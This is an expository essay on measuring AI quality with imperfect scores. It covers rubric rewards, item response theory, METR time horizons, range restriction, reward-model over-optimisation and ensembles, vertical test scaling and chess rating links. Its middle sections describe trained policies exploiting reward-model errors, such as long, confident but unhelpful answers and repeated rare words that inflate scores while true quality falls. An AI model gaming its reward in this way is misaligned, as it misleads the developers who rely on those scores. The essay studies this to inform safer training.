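Errors about bad answers can still be harmful. In the table, the proxy confuses bad answers only with other bad answers. If it swapped the worst 1% with the best 1%, the win rate at β = 0.02 would fall from 98% to 59%. The formula depends on the true quality of whatever the proxy scores highest, which may be very low, as it was for the robot arm that folded up and spun. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it does not cover a proxy that favours some of them for their length or formatting.

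### Criteria from good and great answers

To improve scoring among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers to that prompt and added or changed criteria to separate them. Zhang and colleagues used good pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, great pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from a wider set of strong models. In one medical case, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

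The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the base model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones.

| Source of the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
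|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

One great pair improved agreement about strong answers more than one good pair did, but a good pair helped slightly more with weak answers. Good pairs more often led GPT-4.1 to correct plain errors in the rubric, while great pairs more often led it to split a criterion into finer parts. The percentages for strong pairs are below 50% because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so they don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Many strong answers probably met the same criteria, which is a rating-scale ceiling.

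Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that differences in taste between judges would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure closeness to GPT-4.1's preferences. Great pairs also did better than good ones on separate health and finance benchmarks, which use criteria from human experts. In longer training runs, models trained on the first rubrics or on those from a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while models trained on the diverse rubrics held their gains for much longer.

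These results limit what one can expect from weak examples. In the delta learning experiments, pairs of weak answers gave a language model a useful direction for improvement, and here too a good pair was better than none. But telling the best answers apart required excellent examples, which came from models stronger than the one being trained. Developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to supply such examples.

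### Criteria as test items

A plain sum of points treats a criterion the same way whether nearly every answer meets it or hardly any does. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training keeps updating the network as the policy's answers change. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the answer met and missed, given a prior that most answers are near the average.

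With three criteria of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, equal discriminations of 1 and a standard normal prior, an answer that meets the two easier criteria gets a reward of 0.34. One that meets the two harder criteria but misses the easiest gets 0.25, because missing something so easy is strong evidence of a fault. If each criterion were worth one point, both answers would score two out of three. They would also tie under the logistic curve, so the difference in reward depends on the choice of curve.

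Yazdani and colleagues prove that, once criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points extracts all the available information at every level of quality. With Qwen3.5-4B, their reward produced answers that met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than a points-based reward did, and 2.8 to 5.6 more among the hardest criteria in medicine and science. Each of these results comes from a single training run. Fisher information can also be used to choose which criteria to check. With half the criteria checked, results stayed within 0.1 points of those from the points-based reward when all were checked.

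Like standard test models, the method assumes that there is a single quality and that more of it is always better. It also can't remove a ceiling, because all answers that meet every criterion on a rubric get the same reward however the method weighs the criteria. The rubric still needs harder criteria to separate those answers.

### A test that ran short of hard tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has had this problem with one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a logistic curve to an AI system's successes and failures against those times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the system's time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is close to a Rasch model in which human time sets each task's difficulty.

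In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Models soon approached the limit of what the larger collection could measure. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate and the lower limit a little under half of it, so the data were weaker evidence against a much stronger model than against a much weaker one, as one would expect near a ceiling. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

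Near the ceiling, estimates also depend more on how analysts handle the data. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier ones changed less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

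Equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of the relationship from data. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

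METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, which is scored by how fast a small language model can be trained. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. A speed score has no fixed maximum, so it can distinguish between models that would all pass an ordinary task.

Later that month METR published a larger update, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, AI models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. P(1 − P) is as small when every model fails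 as when every model succeeds, so for now a pass-or-fail mark on this task can't separate the models either. Once some of the designs are good, the results will also depend on how well the researchers can tell the designs apart.

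## Range restriction and the pressure of optimisation

Even a score without a ceiling ranks candidates less reliably when they are all good, because the differences between them are small while the score's errors are as large as before. Psychologists who study hiring encountered this problem early, and Karl Pearson published a correction for it in 1903.

### Why a good test looks weak among the people it selected

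Suppose an employer tests every applicant, hires those with the highest scores, and a year later compares the new employees' scores with their job performance. Even if the test is good, the correlation may be low because of range restriction, since the comparison leaves out the applicants who scored badly and would have performed badly at work.

Let r be the correlation among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among those hired is then

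r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

We can see why by measuring scores and performance in standard deviations of the applicant pool. The best straight line for predicting performance from scores has slope r, and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². Hiring by score shrinks the standard deviation of scores to u, so the predictable part of performance has a standard deviation of ur among those hired. The scatter around the line stays the same. The formula divides the standard deviation of the predictable part by the standard deviation of performance as a whole.

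If the correlation is 0.80 among all applicants and the spread shrinks to 0.3, this gives

0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.37

If applicants' scores are normally distributed, hiring the top half reduces the standard deviation of scores among those hired to 0.60 of that among all applicants, and hiring only the top 1% reduces it to 0.31.

The same formula applies to a reward model if we replace the test score with true quality and job performance with the model's score. If both follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.80, the model ranks about 80% of random pairs correctly. Among answers whose quality has only 0.3 times the standard deviation, it ranks 62% correctly, although its errors are no larger. A reward model can therefore do very well when a developer tests it on a mixture of good and bad behaviour, yet rank good answers little better than chance.

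### Working back from a narrow band

Someone who has seen only weak behaviour might want to use the formula in reverse, to estimate how well a score would work over a wider range:

r = r′ / √(u² + (1 − u²)r′²)

With r′ = 0.37 and u = 0.3, this gives the original 0.80. Gross and Fleischman write in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the correction is valid if the relation is linear with constant scatter and selection depends only on the score.

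Greener and Osburn (1979), in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, compared corrected correlations with the true ones. The correction always helped when the true correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, but was no better than the uncorrected figure when it was between 0.10 and 0.25. The correction was robust to quite uneven scatter but very sensitive to even moderate curvature.

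Curvature is the main danger in reward extrapolation. Suppose the number of cups the robot shelves rises with speed up to the middle of its speed range, then falls symmetrically. If the recordings are spread evenly over only the slower half and show a correlation of 0.5 between speed and cups, the formula scales this up to 0.76 for the full range. The true correlation over the full range is zero. Nobody can detect the mistake from the slow recordings, because the number of cups falls only at speeds that weren't recorded.

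### The dispute over corrections in hiring

Personnel researchers mostly accept the formula but disagree about u. They usually know how widely scores vary among employees, but they often don't know how widely scores varied among applicants.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the field had been using values of u that were far too low. Reviewers had often estimated u from the few studies in which employers hired on the test, then applied it to all the others. But most studies test current employees, whom the employer usually chose by some other method. Hiring half the applicants on the test itself cuts the spread of test scores to 0.60 of its value among all applicants, while hiring half of them on an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5 cuts it only to about 0.92.

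In one European review of 120 studies of cognitive tests, correcting for range restriction and for errors in the performance ratings raised the average correlation with job performance from 0.29 to 0.62. About 78% of the studies were of current employees. Sackett and colleagues ranked structured interviews first, and their estimates for many selection methods were 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier ones. When the spread of applicants' scores was unknown, they preferred to make no correction.

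In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) described situations where testing current employees would involve substantial range restriction. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such situations are uncommon and that the group does favour correction when the necessary information exists.

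Much of the argument concerns an influential 1983 analysis of an American government aptitude test, which put u at 0.67. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) cites a reanalysis of the underlying reports that found 0.77, and adjusts that figure to 0.86. It also estimates u at about 0.94 from a newer and equally large set of studies. Correcting for range restriction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 if u is 0.67, to 0.29 if it is 0.86 and to 0.26 if it is 0.94.

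Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that correcting the figures for some selection methods and leaving others uncorrected distorts the methods' ranking. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, trace part of the problem with corrections to the use of national norms. Applicants for a given job have become more alike as education has spread, so they vary less than the national population. When the correction used data on applicants for each occupation instead, it was minimal in about 75% of cases.

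These researchers disagree about real people who sat tests and applied for jobs. An employer could settle the disagreement by hiring some applicants at random. Behaviour better than any on record has no comparable pool whose spread someone could look up.

### Selecting on a score that contains errors

Hiring narrows the range of test scores without changing what a score means. Training against a reward model can narrow the range and also change what a score means, because it pushes the policy towards high scores, beyond the range in which anyone has checked them. Even within that range, options selected for their high scores are on average worse than those scores suggest when the scores are imperfect.

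Let an answer's score be its true quality V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Since they contribute equally to the variation in scores, answers with score s have an average true quality of s/2, and the other half of their score is, on average, error.

In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On average, the answer picked from 100 has a score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the score rises to 5.4 and the true quality to 2.7. Sampling more answers still improves quality, but the reward model overstates the gain by a growing amount.

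In general, the real share of the advantage is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

which is also the squared correlation between score and quality. Range restriction therefore reduces it. If training produces answers whose quality varies only 0.3 times as much, while the errors vary as before, the real share falls from 50% to 0.09/1.09, or 8%. Further selection among those answers picks out mostly errors.

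Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved a policy. It is the average, over answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers. The training penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually a multiple of this divergence, so researchers call it a KL penalty.

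In the normal example, the best policy under such a penalty improves true quality by the square root of the KL divergence. A divergence of 4 brings a gain of 2, and a divergence of 9 a gain of 3. Quality rises more slowly as the divergence grows but never falls, so independent normal error can explain exaggerated scores but not a policy that gets worse.

### Errors with heavy tails

The outcome can be very different if very large errors are not especially rare. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. We keep only answers whose score reaches a threshold. The table compares normal errors of variance 1 with heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ when x is at least 1.

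| Score required | Good answers among those kept, normal errors | Good answers among those kept, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |

To score 5, a bad answer needs an error of 5, while a good one needs an error of only 4. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that nearly all the answers that pass are good. With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 100 is almost as common as one above 99, so if the passing score is 100, a good answer is barely more likely to pass than a bad one.

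Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of true quality and has a heavy tail of a fairly regular kind, and that very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises, the average true quality of what passes returns to its level before any selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

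A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a policy could give an answer with an error above one million once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15 points, but its KL divergence would be only 0.0003. Picking the better of two answers produces a KL divergence more than 600 times as large. This result does not require error and quality to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

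Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. This holds when quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast as their size grows. But they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate the independence condition.

Selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In the paper's counterexample, quality is normal with variance 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with variance 4, and all others receive no error. Because the errors spread more widely than quality does, very high scores come almost entirely from these middling answers. As the score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because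 the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to score that high. With either limit, selection stops improving quality, whereas with independent errors it would keep improving it.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of text showed no clear sign of heavy tails either, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain about 0.02 points of reward. They did not search every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

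Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but the learner then gets no extra reward for performing above the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would no longer have an incentive to pursue very large profits or avoid very large losses.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Light tails alone do not prevent over-optimisation, the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised against these. The gold model could then score the results at every stage.

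For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and is back where it started at 148. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Best-of-n sampling followed a different curve. For both methods, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model.

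Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between the reward model's error and the answer's quality. The model may greatly overrate an answer because of features that people dislike. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives examples such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare words that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. Both also limit how far a policy can move from the starting model. If the starting model shows some behaviour once in a million attempts, a policy that always shows it has a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. A limit of 8 would rule that policy out even if the behaviour were excellent.

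*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* predicts that repeatedly collecting fresh comparisons would reduce errors on unfamiliar behaviour, but not the overestimation caused by selecting on a noisy score.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted the results of methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judged quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for that particular formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not find an explicit law.

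### Ensembles of reward models

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes the usual training methods as maximising the fitted reward blindly. Like Zhu and colleagues, it proposes pessimism, which means marking down uncertain estimates.

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values and a different data order. They tried scoring each answer by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest, and by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score two answers as follows.

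| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar answer | 9, 8, 9, 3, 9 | 7.6 | 3 | 4.9 |

The unfamiliar answer has the higher mean, but both cautious rules select the familiar one. Choosing the familiar answer avoids a mistake if the unfamiliar one really deserves a 3, but misses the kind of improvement that reward extrapolation is meant to find if it deserves a 9.

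Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao's but reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five models' scores still led to over-optimisation with these noisy labels, but neither cautious rule did. All three rules improved the final gold score, by about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final score. Ensembles can thus let a policy move further from its starting point than a KL penalty alone would.

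*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes giving each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. One version assumes the least favourable distribution, with a penalty for departing from the fitted one. If the fitted distribution is normal, the resulting score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the same form as Coste and colleagues' third rule.

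Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they do not share. Five models fitted to the cup robot's slow runs could all learn to reward speed. They would then agree on a high reward for a run fast enough to tip the cups over, so neither cautious rule would lower it.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach estimates how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The prediction tends to be poor when an answer is unlike those in training, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

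They tested this with best-of-n sampling from Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Method of choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
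|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all. Yu and colleagues attribute this to misleading patterns in the reward model's judgements. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

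Larger networks predicted the reward model's representations more accurately but produced lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well and so were no better at detecting them.

Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original, because these can block better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. Their own penalty varies from answer to answer but still measures familiarity rather than quality. It works well when a model's ordinary answers include correct ones and the task is to choose among them. If a cup-shelving robot has only slow recordings, a fast run that shelves twelve cups and one that breaks them all may be equally unfamiliar, and the method would then penalise both equally.

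## Anchor items and the joining of scales

Slow recordings can't distinguish the two fast runs, but counting the unbroken cups after each run would. Schools face a similar problem when pupils of different ages sit different tests. They can't compare a mark of 15 out of 20 on the younger pupils' test with the same mark on the older pupils' test until the two tests are connected. Testers usually connect them with anchor items, which are questions that appear on both tests.

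### Joining an easy test to a hard one

Suppose younger pupils take test A, older pupils take the harder test B, and three anchor questions appear on both. The testers fit the Rasch model to each test separately. The model determines only differences between abilities and difficulties, so each fit needs a zero point, which software often places at the average ability of the group. Each anchor therefore gets two difficulties, one relative to each group.

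| Anchor | Difficulty on test A | Difficulty on test B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The anchors look easier on test B because the older pupils are better at them. If the anchors have the same underlying difficulty for both groups, the average difference of 1.6 logits is the distance between the two scales' zero points. Adding 1.6 to every ability and difficulty on test B puts them on test A's scale, so an older pupil who scored 0.8 on test B moves to 2.4.

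The third anchor gives a different shift from the other two, and dropping it raises the shift to 1.7. Perhaps the younger pupils had just studied its topic and the older ones had half forgotten it. But if 500 pupils took each test, each difficulty estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, and chance alone would put a given anchor at least 0.3 away from the average of the other two about 8% of the time. The three anchors alone are not enough to show whether the third is faulty.

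Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls the joining of tests for different ages vertical scaling. It is weaker than equating, which makes scores on versions of the same test interchangeable by adjusting for small differences in difficulty. Vertically scaled scores aren't interchangeable because the tests also differ in content and usually in length.

Joining scales with anchor items always requires an assumption. No younger pupil has answered the rest of test B, so testers have to assume that the anchors relate to the rest of the test in the same way for both groups. Reward extrapolation similarly assumes that a relation learned from weak behaviour holds for strong behaviour, but it has no shared items for checking this.

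### What an anchor has to satisfy

An anchor must measure the same thing at both levels. A word problem may test reading in eight-year-olds and arithmetic in ten-year-olds, and the shift then mixes growth in reading with growth in arithmetic. Moses recommends that anchors represent the content of the whole test and make up at least 20 questions or a fifth of it. They should also appear in similar places in the two tests. If testers put the anchors in a separate section that doesn't count towards the mark, pupils must not be able to recognise it, or they may not try as hard.

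An anchor's difficulty must also stay the same each time it is used. If one of the three anchors above leaks and the older pupils then find it 0.9 logits easier, the average shift rises by 0.3 logits. Every older pupil then appears 0.3 logits better, including those who never saw the leak. AI benchmark questions become easier in the same way when they end up in a model's training data.

Finally, the anchors need to be items that both groups sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. If 498 of 500 older pupils answer a question correctly, and we assume for simplicity that the pupils are equally able, their odds of success are 249 to 1, or 5.52 logits. One more mistake would lower this to 5.11. On a question that half the pupils get right, one more mistake would change the figure by only 0.008. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests*, a guide for users of Rasch software, warns that badly matched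 items can add noise and skew the link.

Guessing causes a different error on hard linking items. Suppose a four-option item is three logits above the younger pupils' level. About 5% of them can solve it, but with guessing about 29% get it right, so the Rasch model places it only 0.9 logits above their level. The item then looks about two logits easier for them than it is, which shrinks the estimated distance between them and the older group. Reviewing earlier research in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) name guessing by weak pupils on hard linking items as the main problem with Rasch-type models in vertical scaling.

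### How scaling choices change apparent growth

Testers still have choices to make when the anchor items are sound. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009), Briggs and Weeks built eight vertical scales from the same answers to Colorado's reading tests. They followed one group of pupils from grade 3 to grade 6 and another from grade 4 to grade 7. The scales differed in the item response model, the linking method and the way answers were turned into scores, and all eight were defensible. On every scale, growth slowed as pupils got older. The apparent amount of growth depended on how far the choices had "stretched" or "compressed" the scale.

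In their companion paper on value-added modelling, scales that allowed for guessing and for differences in steepness generally showed more growth in logits, because such models spread scores out more. Dividing growth by the spread of scores removed much of the disagreement, but two scales could still differ by 10% to 20% of a standard deviation in the growth they showed over a single year.

The order of the schools was more robust. Estimates of each school's added value correlated across scales at 0.95 on average and 0.79 at the lowest. Yet when Briggs and Weeks compared two of the scales for grade 5, 155 of 950 schools counted as average on one but as clearly better or worse than average on the other. A district could use either scale for a rough ranking, but if it paid bonuses to schools above a cut-off, the choice of scale would change which schools received them.

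The choice of anchors also affects measured growth. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, used mathematics tests from grades 3 to 7. The anchors shared by neighbouring grades can be questions written for the lower grade or the upper one. Measured growth was much larger with upper-grade anchors than with lower-grade ones, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade anchors also seemed less comparable across grades.

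Teaching is a likely reason. If a school teaches division in grade 4, questions on division will show a much larger gap between grades 3 and 4 than questions on addition. Moses, citing Kolen and Brennan's standard textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, distinguishes growth in what a particular grade teaches from growth across the whole subject. Testers can measure the second kind by giving pupils in every grade the same extra test, covering the full range, and using it as the anchor.

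In the 1980s, whether weak pupils appeared to be catching up could depend on the method used to build the scale. Scales built with item response models tended to show pupils' scores drawing closer together with age, while scales built with older methods generally showed them moving apart. Moses reports that researchers never found a definite cause, though they suspected early estimation methods and tests that measured several traits at once. Most scales built since have not shown the gap between scores narrowing.

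### Chains of overlapping levels

Few questions suit both a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, so testers join distant levels through the levels between them. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, demonstrates this with simulated answers from 1,000 pupils in each of grades 3 to 6. Each test has 20 questions and shares ten with each neighbouring grade's test. The true gains from one grade to the next are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits, and the three links produce estimates of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The sum of the estimates is within 0.02 of the true total of 1.8, partly because their errors cancelled.

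In the simulation, the anchors kept their difficulty and the Rasch model was correct by design. If the errors of n links are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, the total error has a standard deviation of s√n. For ten links with errors of 0.1 logit, that is 0.32 logit. But if every link is biased by 0.1 logit in the same direction, the biases add up to an error of 1.0 logit after ten links. Using more anchors per link reduces the independent errors but not the shared bias.

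A shared bias is hard to notice in any one link. Suppose developers compare each new language model only with the one before it, and the judges favour the newer model by 0.1 logit because its answers are longer. Between two equally good models, the judges would pick the newer one 52.5% of the time. Detecting this bias with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 comparisons. After ten rounds, the scale would predict that the last model beats an equally good first one 73% of the time. Developers collect fresh comparisons from each improved model to keep their reward models accurate. This builds the same kind of chain unless some of the comparisons include models from more than one round back.

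Comparisons that skip levels can expose the bias, as long as they don't share it. But skipping too many levels doesn't help, because the weaker model almost never wins. If ten real steps of one logit each separate two models, the weaker one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons.

Testers can also fit all the levels at once, which removes the separate links and their errors. But Briggs and Weeks point out that if the trait changes from level to level, a joint fit can spread the resulting bias over the whole scale, whereas separate links may contain it. According to Winsteps' guide, long chains need more care than usual even in a joint fit.

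### Chess engines and human players

Chess ratings use the Bradley–Terry curve, with points instead of logits as the unit. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one logit is about 174 points. A draw counts as half a win. A player can join the scale only by playing games.

In *Real engine ELO*, a computer chess forum discussion, De Billoëz (2026) asked why the program Stockfish had almost 3800 points on a list for fast games but 3600 on one for slower games, when the best human had about 2800. John Kominek, who tests chess programs, replied that the two lists are unconnected pools. Each list accurately describes its own games, but neither shows how Stockfish would do against a person.

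Serious games between top players and top programs would link their rating scales, but Kominek doubts that anyone will arrange them without a sponsor's prize money. Each game would also add little, because with a lead of 800 points the program should score 99%, and a result that predictable provides about 4% as much information as an even game.

When programs and humans were closer in strength, the Swedish Chess Computer Association tried to keep its program ratings in line with human ratings. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*, it corrected the whole list seven times between 1985 and 2000, each time downwards, by about 280 points in total. Independent errors would probably have produced some upward corrections, so the list seems to have had a shared bias. Kominek suggests a mechanism that could stretch such a scale. Strong human players score less against much weaker ones than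 their ratings predict, perhaps because people sometimes settle for a quick draw, while programs play on.

Today's bridges mostly run through weaker programs that play against people online. Pettersson (2025), in *How Chessiverse Bot Ratings Work*, describes a company that uses "anchor bots" to match the ratings of more than 600 programs to those on Lichess, a free chess site. The Computer Chess Index (2026) also runs programs on Lichess, and its results so far give the rough conversion

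Lichess rating ≈ index rating / 1.8225 + 987

This changes the unit as well as the zero. The two ratings agree at about 2190, but a program rated 3600 on the index would have only about 2960 on Lichess. A single shift, like the 1.6 logits between tests A and B, would have been badly wrong at one end or the other. According to the index, the two scales aren't directly comparable. Converting a Lichess rating to an international tournament rating takes one more link.

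Even rating lists for chess programs disagree with one another. In the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the original poster says two major lists differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for programs about as strong as good amateurs, and blames the software that calculates the ratings.

Kominek also ran an experiment, described in the thread De Billoëz started, that shows how a chain can go wrong with no humans involved. Different versions of Stockfish played one another only when examining up to about 262,000 positions per move. Beyond that, up to 537 million positions, each version played only against itself with a larger or smaller allowance. On the resulting scale, versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Version 10 came out ahead of version 11, but when Kominek later had those two play 648 games at the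 largest allowance, version 11 scored 55.6%.

The older versions had gained their points by exploiting mistakes in weaker copies of themselves. The later ones, which judge positions with a neural network, could always draw from some of the starting positions. If the weaker side can force a draw in half its games, the stronger side can't score more than 75%, so the measured gap can't exceed 191 points however much stronger that side becomes. Kominek now keeps as many games as possible between different versions, since the errors from missing connections can be much larger than the calculated error bars.

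### One index for many AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks have the same problem as school tests, because the best models soon get nearly everything right on the easy ones and early models fail almost everything on the hard ones. The research group Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index in October 2025 to put both on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats a whole benchmark much as test theory treats a single question:

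score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. The program fits all three to a large table of scores with many gaps. The models serve as anchors, since a model scored on two benchmarks connects them. Epoch sets the zero and the unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

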